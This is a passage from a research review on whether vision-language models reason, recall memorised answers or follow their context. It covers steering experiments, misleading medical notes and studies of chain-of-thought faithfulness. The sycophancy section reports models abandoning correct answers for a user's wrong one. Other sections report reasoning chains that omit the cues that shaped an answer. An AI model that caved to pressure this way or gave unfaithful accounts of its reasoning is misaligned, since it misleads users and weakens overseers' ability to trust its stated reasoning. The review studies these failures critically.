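Training the model on its own successful solutions to text problems, paired with pictures of those problems, raised its accuracy on pictures from 30.7% to 92.7% while leaving the image encoder unchanged. Since the solutions were its own, the model probably learned mainly to write out its steps when given a picture.

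Sun and colleagues call this reluctance to reason the main cause of the gap between text and images. Their evidence is strong for Qwen3-VL-8B on arithmetic but weaker as support for a general claim. GPT-5.2 scored about the same on text (95.8%) and pictures (96.5%). Pixtral-12B also wrote less for pictures than for text (22 characters instead of 115), but its accuracy was slightly higher (8.1% instead of 3.8%). Training only Qwen3-VL-8B's image encoder still raised accuracy on pictures to 85.3%, so how the encoder represents a picture seems to affect whether the model reasons about it.

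Small changes in presentation had large effects on accuracy, even though they left the mathematics unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the arithmetic problems when the whole prompt was in the picture, but 4.5% when the instruction came as text and only the problem was in the picture. Changing the font shifted some models' accuracy by up to 38 points. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the model had memorised the problems in one format.

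These results are consistent with the small gains from reasoning in Humanity's First Exam. Once a model has transcribed an arithmetic problem, it has all the information it needs in text and can solve the problem by reasoning, but arithmetic can't determine how many mugs are in a photograph.

### Extra context that shortens the chain

Irrelevant text can shorten reasoning too. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models 400 text-only problems at the level of the mathematics olympiad, either alone or after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays:

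| Model | Accuracy: problem alone | After Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens: problem alone | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |

Most of the text missing from the shorter reasoning chains was the model checking its answer. On an easier set of problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner with the extra passage, but the chain after that answer was 36% shorter.

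A further experiment shows that the passage itself made the model more likely to stop reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning chains and let Qwen3-32B continue them. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no extra text in the prompt, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, it also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often. The reasoning before the cut was identical in both conditions, so it can't explain these differences.

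It is less clear how much the missing checks lower accuracy. The largest cut, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions as the second turn of a conversation, and it lowered accuracy by less than one point. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to Qwen3.5-27B's shortened chains raised accuracy only from 67.8% to 68.5%. Also removing the Shakespeare passage raised it to 69.3%, still well below the 74.5% the model scored when given the problem alone. Gemma's accuracy rose more, from 67.0% to 68.3% with the passage in place and 71.8% without it.

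Asking for more effort didn't prevent the shortening either. It made gpt-oss-120b write about 14% more both with and without the passage, but the passage still halved its reasoning chains. Fine-tuning a small open model on prompts with irrelevant text restored the length of its chains on mathematics problems, but the Shakespeare passage still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before fine-tuning. The passage apparently makes the reasoning less effective as well as shorter.

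Adding material to a question can therefore lower accuracy without misleading the model. The model still works on the right problem but checks its work less.

### Learning a rule from the material supplied

The tests so far use familiar kinds of problems. It is easier to judge whether a model can follow its context when the context contains a rule the model can't have learned in training.

*MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 102 tasks of this type. In each, the model receives teaching material, such as diagrams of a board game with altered rules, an assembly manual or a series of video frames, and then a new case to solve. A response passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning passed the most tasks, 26.5%, though it met 76.6% of the individual checklist items. Without extended reasoning, it passed 14.7%.

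The team then gave GPT-5.4 different versions of 24 tasks whose content they could express in words:

| What the model received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The new case without the teaching material | 0% |
| The original task | 37.5% |
| The original task, with the new case also described in words | 62.5% |
| Both the teaching material and the new case in words only | 75.0% |

The model solved nine tasks with the teaching material and none without it. The zero is partly a result of how the tasks were chosen, since Chen and colleagues had revised or dropped synthetic tasks that a model could solve without the material. But the nine successes are direct evidence that a model can take an unfamiliar rule from its input and apply it to a new picture. Anyone who holds that models only retrieve patterns from training has to explain how retrieval produced these successes.

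When everything was given in words, the model passed twice as many tasks as it did originally. So more than half of its failures on these 24 tasks came from getting information out of the images, or from finding the right information among them. That share is probably an overestimate, because the text versions were also tidier than the originals. Some of the six remaining failures were on long simulations in which the model has to update a situation many times, and a few may be due to the wording of the checklist. Nobody measured how people would do on these tasks.

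A larger benchmark, *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 3,443 items at three levels: finding evidence in the context, applying new facts from it, and learning new knowledge from it. In preliminary results for six models, the open model InternVL3.5-30B had the best overall score, 0.28 out of 1.

That model also scored highest on learning new knowledge, with 0.35, but this is little evidence that it follows supplied rules. In 581 of the 677 items at that level, the model must predict the findings of a medical paper from the sections before its results, and general medical knowledge helps with that. On the other 96 items, which do test new rules and information supplied in tables, four of the six models scored zero and the best scored 0.09. Wei and colleagues report that prior knowledge overrode the context in some failures, but they give no count. Their benchmark therefore shows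 that the tasks are hard, but not how often prior knowledge is the reason.

### When following the context is the mistake

Following the context, which the discussion above treats as a success, can lead a model to a wrong answer when the prompt contains false statements.

One form of this is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested it with questions about clock faces, tissue images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again with a message in favour of a wrong answer. In one setting the message came with the question, and in the other it came after the model had already answered. These are the average shares of answers that changed to the user's wrong answer:

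| Model | Message with the question | Message after the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |

Flatly stating the wrong answer alongside the question changed the most answers, 58% on average. Claims of authority changed 45%, and appeals to what other people think changed 40%. The length of the reasoning chain had no consistent relationship with how often a model changed its answer.

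The effect was strongest on PathVQA, the yes-or-no questions about tissue images. When the message came after the first answer, the judges found signs of giving in to the user in almost 96% of Claude's chains. However, the five models had at first answered only 53% to 66% of these questions correctly, and guessing would give 50%, so many of the correct answers they abandoned were probably lucky guesses. A model that can't interpret a tissue image has some reason to defer to a person who seems sure, so the PathVQA results partly measure how little the models knew. This is less of a concern for the mathematical problems, where models also gave in often but could have worked out the correct answer.

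In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) studied misleading context in medicine, where the wrong information comes from documents instead of an insistent user. They asked ten models to choose the main finding in each of 240 chest X-rays from 12 options. Each model saw the X-ray alone and then with extra material that was either reliable or misleading, such as a preliminary note, an earlier report, an earlier X-ray or an arrow drawn on the image. A radiologist chose one plausible wrong finding for each case, and all the misleading material pointed to it.

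Two measures separate being disturbed from being misled. Among the cases that a model gets right from the X-ray alone,

switch rate = (cases it gets wrong with the extra material) / (all these cases)

alignment = (cases where it gives the suggested wrong finding) / (cases it gets wrong with the extra material)

Averaged over the models, the switch rate was 46% to 78% for the different kinds of misleading text and 36% to 62% for misleading visual material. The share of switched answers that matched the suggested finding differed much more, at 74.6% after misleading text and 17.6% after misleading visual material. Random switching among the 11 wrong options would give about 9%.

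The models mostly adopted what the text stated. When an earlier X-ray or a misplaced arrow changed the models' answers, it mostly didn't push them toward a particular option. Run-to-run variation might account for some of the switches, but it can't explain why three quarters of them went to one particular wrong option.

As with the tissue images, the models weren't good at the task to begin with. From the X-ray alone, GPT-5.5 identified 30.4% of the findings and Claude Opus 4.7 identified 21.2%. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose to 70.8% with a reliable preliminary note and fell to 10.8% with a misleading one. The reliable notes came from the radiology report for the same X-ray, so they largely contained the answer. GPT-5.5 seems to have relied on the note whether or not it was true.

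The models in Lee and colleagues' study had to answer without a reasoning chain, so the results don't show whether reasoning would have exposed the conflict between the note and the X-ray. The sycophancy results give little reason to expect that it would, since those models did produce a reasoning chain first.

The models changed their answers when a user disagreed or a note contained a different diagnosis, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they mainly repeat memorised answers. They followed the context too readily, but they followed its text more than its images, so editing an image may not change an answer that one false sentence would change.

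### Does the written chain show what produced the answer?

Reading a model's step-by-step reasoning can show whether it used the picture only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. If the reasoning is not faithful, a model can write that it counted five legs and answer "five" without having used the picture.

The most direct test is to change the model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had switched to a wrong answer under all five kinds of pressure. They kept the image and the user's message, replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, and had it give only a final answer. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of cases on MathVision, a set of competition math problems with figures, but in only 31.4% on PathVQA.

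The chain therefore largely determines the answer to multi-step problems, at least in the three models the team could test this way. Part of the effect may be copying, if the restored chain already stated the result. But the models could have copied from the PathVQA chains in the same way, and they usually gave the user's answer instead. The chain seems to matter less when a question depends on a quick judgement about an image, which fits the finding that extra reasoning effort does little for vision.

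Even when a chain of reasoning determines the answer, it may not show why the model wrote a particular step. GPT-4o could have misplaced the corner because it read the graph imprecisely or because it relied on an expectation about absolute values. Either way, the chain would contain the same sentence and lead to the same wrong conclusion.

Models' step-by-step reasoning can also omit cues that influenced their answers. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) added biasing cues to questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned them. Even models trained for reasoning rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image, but models mentioned explicit cues in the text more often. Some chains reasoned correctly and then abruptly switched to another answer, as small models sometimes did in Humanity's First Exam.

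The reasoning chains in Rodionov and colleagues' study have a similar gap. The Shakespeare passage substantially shortened the model's reasoning, but the chains either didn't mention it or briefly dismissed it as irrelevant, so someone who read only a chain would conclude that the passage had no effect.

A chain can also describe the image wrongly and still reach the right answer, as Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Journey Before Destination*. They separated the steps that describe the image from the steps that reason about it, and used other models to check the descriptions against the image. Rewriting the inaccurate descriptions made the chains more accurate but left the accuracy of the final answers about the same. Many of the false descriptions therefore probably did not determine the answer, as with the newer models on the VRIQ puzzles.

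Training may encourage models to appear to look at an image without depending on what it shows. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, studied models whose reasoning chains mix text with visual material. They altered the text and the visual parts separately and measured how much the answer changed. They concluded that the visual part was unfaithful and blamed the reward used in reinforcement learning, which encouraged models to include visual material in the right format whether or not it was correct.

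Faithfulness is hard to measure. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks use questions with a correct answer, so their results mix the effects of unfaithful reasoning and question difficulty. A model's muddled reasoning about a hard image may accurately reflect its confusion.

Whether a model's step-by-step reasoning mentions a changed detail is weak evidence of whether the model used it. Changing the input or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes is more reliable than reading the reasoning.

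## Evidence from inside the models

A reasoning chain can leave out what produced the answer, so some researchers examine the calculations inside the model instead. They need access to the model's parameters, which rules out GPT-6.2 Astra and its commercial rivals. The experiments on how models weigh images against knowledge therefore use open models, most of them small, and the experiments on recall and reasoning use small text-only models.

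### Activations, directions and interventions

A model processes its input in a stack of layers, often about 30. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, including the tokens that represent patches of the image. Unlike the parameters, activations change with every input. The model computes the first word of its answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

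A direction is a list of numbers, the same length as an activation. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the first was large whenever the picture showed something blue. The direction (1, 0) would then measure blueness. To score the activation (3, 1), we multiply the two lists position by position and add the results, which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a useful direction usually mixes many of them.

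Ablation removes part of the activations. For example, removing the blue direction turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), and if the model then stops answering "blue", the answer depended on that part. Steering adds a multiple of a direction. Adding the blue direction twice to (3, 1) gives (5, 1), and this kind of change might make the model call a red strawberry blue. In patching, a related method, researchers copy activations from one run into another, such as from a run with a red strawberry into a run with a blue one.

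Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a fact such as the colour from the activations. But *From Perception to Integration* (2026) points out that a successful readout doesn't prove that the model will use the information. Steering shows that a change in the activations can produce an answer, but the model may make the same error for another reason without steering.

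### Blue strawberries

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a dataset called Visual CounterFact for such experiments. They collected photographs of objects with a well-known colour, all on white backgrounds, and changed the hue while keeping the texture and shading. This gave 575 pairs of ordinary and recoloured pictures. For another 877 pairs, they took two objects whose real sizes differ at least tenfold and resized them so that the smaller one appears larger, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry.

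Each picture comes with two questions. "What color is this strawberry?" asks about the image, and "What color are most strawberries?" asks about the world. Three models with about 7 billion parameters answered the colour questions as follows:

| Model | "This", recoloured picture | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", recoloured picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 81.74% | 84.17% | 37.91% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.65% | 87.13% | 47.48% |
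| Janus-Pro | 82.61% | 84.52% | 43.30% |

The models could report the altered colour, but they often also reported it when asked about strawberries in general. With five-legged dogs, models failed in the opposite way, giving the usual number of legs instead of the visible number. This may be because a large patch of colour is much easier to read than a leg count.

Golovanevsky and colleagues followed the conflict through the network by applying the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. For LLaVA-Next with the "most" question, the probability of "red" rose in the middle and later layers before "blue" overtook it near the end. They conclude that models start from memory and shift towards the image. This pattern is less general than they suggest, because the leading answer changed at some layer on 58%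 of the colour questions for LLaVA-Next, but on only 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. When Janus-Pro's leading answer did change, it moved towards the remembered colour more often than towards the visible one.

The steering direction is the average difference between the two questions:

v = (1/D) Σᵢ (hᵢ("this") − hᵢ("most"))

Here hᵢ is the activation at the last token for recoloured or resized picture i, and D is the number of pictures. Adding v at several neighbouring layers pushes the model towards the image, and subtracting it pushes the model towards memory. The team applied this to questions that the model had answered incorrectly and counted how many answers flipped:

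| Model | Colour: towards image | Colour: towards memory | Size: towards image | Size: towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

Steering clearly has a large effect, and it works better towards the image than towards memory. But v is the difference between two instructions, so steering with it may mainly change which question the model answers. In that case, v would be a good way to control the model but not necessarily the cause of the original errors.

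### Which comes first, the image or memory?

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) later studied the same recoloured pictures and found the reverse order. They patched activations between a run in which the model was asked for the visible colour and a run in which it was asked for the usual one. Visual information took effect 3 to 19 layers earlier than remembered information. The two studies' methods measure different things, and applying the final output step to a middle layer can misread activations that later layers would still transform. It therefore remains unclear which kind of information takes effect first, even for these pictures.

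Lietzow and colleagues also looked for the components responsible among the attention heads, which move information between tokens, and found that 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads had a strong effect. Ablating the heads that promoted the requested answer switched 68% to 96% of the answers to questions about the usual colour to the visible colour, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers to questions about the visible colour. They infer that models report what the image shows by default and need these heads to answer from knowledge instead.

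The main comparison changed the prompt and kept the picture fixed, so the heads may partly carry out the instruction in the word "usually". When the team picked heads by changing the picture instead, ablating them flipped up to 40.6% of the answers about the visible colour. The asymmetry remained but was weaker.

### Encoded but not used?

In those experiments, the models answered from memory because the question required it. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied models that are shown a blue banana and answer "yellow" even when the question is about the picture. They tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

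For each banana, researchers measured how far the activations moved when the blue picture replaced a yellow one. The activations moved about as far on questions the model got wrong as on those it got right, whereas they should have moved less on the wrong ones if weak perception caused the errors. In LLaVA-Next, the average distance was 3.82 when the model answered from the image and 3.75 when it answered from memory. Probes also read the colour from early layers about as accurately in both cases.

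This is good evidence that the colour usually reaches the language model. The rest of the argument is weaker. The gap between the two answers' final scores correlated with success at 0.847, but success was itself defined by which score was higher. Patching in the activations of all tokens from the yellow banana changed 60% to 84% of answers from "blue" to "yellow", which is unsurprising because it amounts to showing the model a yellow banana partway through. The team's steering method improved results by at most 3.8 points and made some worse.

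Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested more directly what the activations contain. They trained an image generator to redraw pictures from a model's final-layer image tokens. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, so it was unlikely to add an extra leg by itself. They then used it to redraw the altered animals from VLMBias, on which three small models had scored close to zero. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93% to 98% of them.

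The models therefore kept information about the extra leg in some form, but that doesn't mean they had counted it. A photograph file also records all five legs without counting them. Li and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. For that to be right, "using" has to include counting, which many researchers would call part of perception.

Their second experiment tested whether models can control their use of an image. They gave six models 3,049 altered pictures, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert, and told them either to consider only the image or to ignore it. A model passed on a picture only if it preferred the right answer under both instructions. The six models averaged 14.7%, below the 25% that random choices would give, because a model that always relies on the image, or always on what it already knows, fails under one of the two instructions.

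| Condition | Passed both instructions |
|---|---|
| Original models, with instructions | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuned models, with instructions | 52.7% |
| Original models, steered along a learned direction | 37.7% |
| Original models, steered along a random direction | 5.9% |
| Original models, with a sentence instead of a picture | 43.4% |

The random-direction control shows that disturbing the activations doesn't help by itself. The fine-tuning used only questions about places and times, but it also helped with colour and size. Models can evidently learn to choose between sources, and *Grounding on Request* (2026) found that this takes very few extra parameters. Counting and judging weight improved least, though, which suggests that models also have trouble working out those answers from the picture.

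Comparing pictures with sentences as evidence supports this reading. When told to ignore the evidence, models succeeded about 69% of the time with either kind. When told to follow it, they succeeded 73.9% of the time with a sentence and 45.7% with a picture. Part of this difference arises because a sentence states the answer outright, while a model has to extract it from a picture.

### Clarity and expectation together

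If the choice between image and memory were entirely separate from perception, blurring a picture should matter little as long as the detail stays visible. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested this in eleven open models with pictures such as a pirate who has an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They described the probability p that the model gives the image's answer as

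log(p / (1 − p)) = a·log τ − b·π + c

where τ is the clarity of the picture, which falls as blur or noise increases, and π is how strongly the model prefers the familiar answer when it sees no picture. Both weights, a and b, were positive in all eleven models, though b was statistically uncertain in one. The two effects also added up without noticeably changing each other, so a clearer picture helps whether the expectation is weak or strong.

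It is therefore hard to attribute an error to perception or expectation alone, since either a blurrier picture or a stronger expectation could change the same answer. The formula also explains only 3% to 10% of the differences between questions, so most of what determines a particular answer is still unknown.

On clear pictures, sharpening the eagle or raising its contrast didn't increase the share of image-based answers in any of the nine models tested. On heavily blurred pictures, restoring just the eagle raised that share by 10 to 35 percentage points. Poor image quality therefore explains some errors, but not the ones on clear pictures.

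Vankadaru and DuTell also traced how the evidence moves through the network. In the early layers it is at the image tokens, and it reaches the last token between 53% and 74% of the way through. This probably explains why two earlier studies conflict. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues flipped almost no answers by patching only the last token, but they often intervened before the evidence had arrived there. Lietzow and colleagues found large effects at the last token, mostly in later layers.

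The evidence took much the same route through the model whether the picture matched or contradicted the model's expectation. Answering "parrot" for an eagle therefore doesn't come from a separate mode that someone could switch off. In most models, ablating 20 attention heads that write the answer supported by the image reversed 4% to 25% of the image-based answers. Tripling the heads' effect recovered only 12% to 33% of the answers that expectation had overridden.

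The results also depend on the kind of picture. Steering gave no overall gain in a test of three LLaVA models with natural photographs. For commercial systems, Vankadaru and DuTell could only vary the picture and compare the answers. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gave fewer image-based answers when the picture was degraded, which fits the formula but doesn't show that they work the same way inside.

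### A direction between reasoning and recall

Learned expectations are only one kind of stored pattern. For the broader question of whether a model reasons or recalls, the boldest claim comes from Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They worked with text-only models and two groups of questions. One group needs reasoning, such as "What is (5 + 2) × 3?", and the other needs memory, such as "What is the capital of the USA?" At each layer, the direction is the difference between the average activations at the last token:

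r = (average h over reasoning questions) − (average h over memory questions)

The questions came from six datasets, including GSM8k, which tests reasoning, and PopQA, which tests memory of facts. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question needs. Its ratings agreed well with the questions' scores along r, with rank correlations of 0.84 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B.

The team then steered four models by adding α·r to the activations, with a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions. They tuned α on separate examples. These are some of the accuracies before and after:

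| Model | GSM8k | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 49.0% → 53.1% | 24.2% → 33.5% | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 61.9% → 63.5% | 29.2% → 44.7% | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% → 36.2% | 20.8% → 21.7% | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.5% → 12.3% | 11.3% → 16.5% | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

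Most of the large gains are on MMLU-Pro, while those on GSM8k and PopQA are between 0.8 and 4.1 points. These are base models, which haven't had the usual tuning for answering questions, so some of the gains may come from steering helping them produce answers in the expected form. The table also doesn't include a comparison with steering in a random direction, which Li and colleagues' experiment shows is worth including.

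Hong and colleagues also tested the models on GSM-Symbolic, the templates with new names and numbers. When they pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on these new versions than on GSM8k, where a slight push raised it a little. They suspect that the models had seen GSM8k in training and were partly recalling its answers. They may be right, but the new versions also contain larger numbers, and any disturbance that weakens a model's arithmetic would lower accuracy more on them too.

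The results therefore do not fully support the word "mediated" in the title. The direction separates two kinds of question, and moving a model's activation along it changes accuracy. Neither result shows that models fail changed questions because their activations lie too far towards memory. A maths problem also differs from a question about a capital city in vocabulary and answer format, and r includes those differences.

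### What happens to the direction after training

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how well vocabulary alone distinguishes reasoning questions from factual ones. The study used 200 of each, roughly matched for length, and the small text model Qwen3-0.6B. A single direction inside the model separated the two sets with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only which words each question contained reached 96%. Because the words alone distinguish the questions so well, a direction that separates them is weak evidence that the model switches between reasoning and recall.

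Nabi then recomputed the direction in a public version of the model trained with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier. The new direction still sorted the questions almost perfectly, but it differed from the old one. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged 0.45 across the layers and fell as low as 0.17.

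Nabi concludes that the information survives further training but the direction that carries it doesn't stay fixed. I would put it a little less strongly. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.45 means a good part of the old direction remained. Nabi also didn't report how well the old direction sorts questions in the new model, which anyone who wanted to reuse it would need to know. The study makes no causal claim and covers one very small model. Still, anyone who steers a model with a direction computed before further training should recompute it afterwards.

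### Do recall and reasoning use separate parts?

A single direction between reasoning and recall suggests that a model switches between two modes. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Reason to Rote*. They trained tiny models from scratch, so they knew exactly which answers the models had to memorise. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had a wrong answer. For instance, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. The model could reproduce these wrong answers only by memorising them.

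The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers in its training data. Early in training, it gave the correct first digit even for the examples with wrong answers. After it had memorised those answers, the researchers applied its final output step to each of its four layers. At the third layer, the first digit was correct for about 50% of these examples and matched the memorised answer for about 10%. At the fourth, it matched the memorised answer for almost all of them. So the model was still doing much of the addition before it produced the memorised wrong answer.

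A second task shows that recall can depend on the reasoning steps. The model learned facts such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", and had to answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When Du and colleagues removed the information about Drew from the activations, the model got worse at working out answers. It also got worse, though by less, at recalling memorised wrong answers, which doesn't require knowing who Drew is. Recall and reasoning used heavily overlapping parts of the network.

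In these models, recall relied on the parts used for reasoning and didn't replace them. If larger models work similarly, this could help explain why Park and colleagues' most contaminated copy of Qwen2-VL still solved 56% of the altered questions. Recall would also be hard to remove, because ablating the shared parts would damage reasoning too.

Findings from toy models are hard to extend to real benchmarks, however. Du and colleagues could tell recall from calculation because the memorised answers were wrong. A leaked benchmark answer is normally correct, so both processes produce the same word, and reading that word from a middle layer can't show which one was used.

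## An experiment that would separate the explanations

If someone edits a question so that a different answer becomes correct, a model that recalls its answer should keep giving the old one. If the edit only rewords the question, that model may answer incorrectly. A model that reasons should answer both versions correctly.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, the January 2026 study that set out this logic, tried it on three open text-only models. The problems came from a set of 250 school arithmetic questions in 11 languages. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it had solved in at least one of ten attempts without writing any reasoning, since recall is most plausible there. They then either changed a single number or reworded the text. These are the results in English:

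| Model size (parameters) | Old answer after a number change: no reasoning | With reasoning | Correct after a paraphrase: no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

The researchers conclude that the models had memorised some of the problems but mostly worked out the answers. The evidence for reasoning is somewhat stronger than it appears in the table, because about 10% of the number changes did not change the correct answer. If the largest model solved all of those problems, it gave the original answer, which was now wrong, to only about 11% of the others when it could reason and about 24% when it could not.

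Old answers were more common in Swahili than in English, with a Swahili rate of 52% for the smallest model without reasoning. Recall of the published problems should produce the opposite pattern, because the originals are in English and surely far more widespread than Swahili versions. Some of the old answers may therefore come from poor reading of the question, the text counterpart of weak perception. However, the Swahili figure probably rests on few problems, since the model was weak in that language.

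The paraphrase results without reasoning are harder to interpret because a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts may fail all of the next ten even if the wording stays the same. The 70% to 86% therefore needs to be compared with results from a second round of the unchanged questions.

With images, giving the original answer after an edit is even weaker evidence of recall. If a picture of a dog is edited to add a fifth leg, a model may still answer "four" because dogs usually have four legs, even if it has never seen the picture or the question before.

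### What each explanation predicts

The first three columns of this table compare the model's answers with its answers to the original question. The other three cover questions the model fails after an edit and what should happen to those failures.

| Explanation | Paraphrase | Answer-changing edit | Newly written matched question | Accurate description instead of the image | Repeated attempts | More reasoning |
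|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled items | Little change if light, a drop if heavy | Old answer | Lower accuracy | Uncertain, since the image may trigger the recall | Same old answer | Fewer old answers if the model can solve the problem |
| Learned expectations | No change | Familiar answer if the edit breaks the expectation | No change if equally typical | Most errors disappear | Mostly the same familiar answer | Small gain |
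| Weak perception | No change | Errors where the new detail is hard to see, often near misses | No change if equally clear | Most errors disappear | Same questions fail, but the wrong answer may vary | Small gain |
| Random variation | Losses and gains cancel out | Occasional errors without a pattern | No change | Occasional errors remain | Right on some attempts | Fewer slips in multi-step work |
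| Faulty items | A drop if the new wording is unclear | People disagree with the answer key too | A drop if the new questions are harder | Errors disappear only if the image was the unclear part | Same "wrong" answer, often from several models | No gain |
| Context-following | Still correct | New answer | No change | Few errors to begin with | Correct nearly every time | Gain on multi-step problems |

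A model can fit different rows on different questions, so the table applies to groups of questions, not to a model as a whole.

The rows for learned expectations and weak perception are almost identical. They differ mainly in which wrong answer the model gives, and in whether a surprising subject or an unclear picture makes a question hard. An experiment has to vary how surprising the subject is separately from how clear the picture is.

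### Crossing familiarity with alteration

A crossed design tests every combination of two factors, here the kind of animal and its number of legs. One set of pictures could show dogs with four or five legs. The other could show invented creatures that have no usual number of legs, also drawn with four or five. An extra leg makes counting slightly harder in both sets, but it contradicts an expectation only for the dogs.

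Suppose a model gets these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Subject | Unaltered (four legs) | Altered (five legs) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (dogs) | 98% | 70% | 28 points |
| Unfamiliar (creatures) | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

effect of familiarity = (98 − 70) − (92 − 88) = 28 − 4 = 24 points

The 4-point drop is the effect of an extra leg when the model has not learned a usual number of legs. If the two sets are otherwise equally difficult, familiarity explains the remaining 24 points of the drop for dogs.

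Only 18 of the 24 points reflect harm from the model's expectation that dogs have four legs. That is how much worse it does on five-legged dogs than on five-legged creatures. The other 6 points reflect help from the same expectation, since the model does 6 points better on ordinary dogs than on four-legged creatures.

Scores near 100% leave little room for differences, so comparing odds is a useful check. The odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 21 for the dogs (from 49 to 2.3) and by a factor of 1.6 for the creatures, so the conclusion holds on either scale. The sample also has to be large enough. With 50 independent pictures in each of the four groups, the 95% interval around the 24 points would run from about 6 to 42, and with 200 in each group it would run from about 15 to 33.

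The experiment can separate the explanations only if the legs are equally hard to count in both sets of images. If the dogs' fifth leg is half hidden behind the others while the creatures' fifth leg is in plain view, weak perception could produce the same 24-point gap.

Wang and colleagues' experiment with worked examples in the prompt comes closest to this design. Besides ordinary and altered pictures of familiar subjects, it includes a "simple" setting with abstract pictures and a "no-prior" setting where the prompt says "target object" instead of naming the subject. The two largest models gained more from the examples on familiar subjects than on the abstract pictures, where they already did well without examples. But because the abstract pictures don't come in altered and unaltered versions, they can be used to test whether a model has the basic skill but not to measure how much an alteration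 lowers accuracy when the model has no expectation about the picture.

Alzahrani and colleagues made familiar subjects harder to recognise instead. They blurred everything in their altered pictures except the parts that the model had to count. Across 16 models, average accuracy rose by 4.3 points and the share of familiar answers fell by 4.8 points, so correct answers replaced most of the lost familiar ones. The effect is small, but blurring can't hide the subject completely, because a sharp leg or feather still reveals it. Invented creatures avoid that problem, though they are harder to match to the dogs in every other respect.

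### Wrong answers and text descriptions

In the invented example, the model gets 30 of every 100 five-legged dogs wrong. If it answers "four" in 24 of those 30 cases, or 80%, a learned expectation that dogs have four legs would explain those answers, but so would overlooking one leg.

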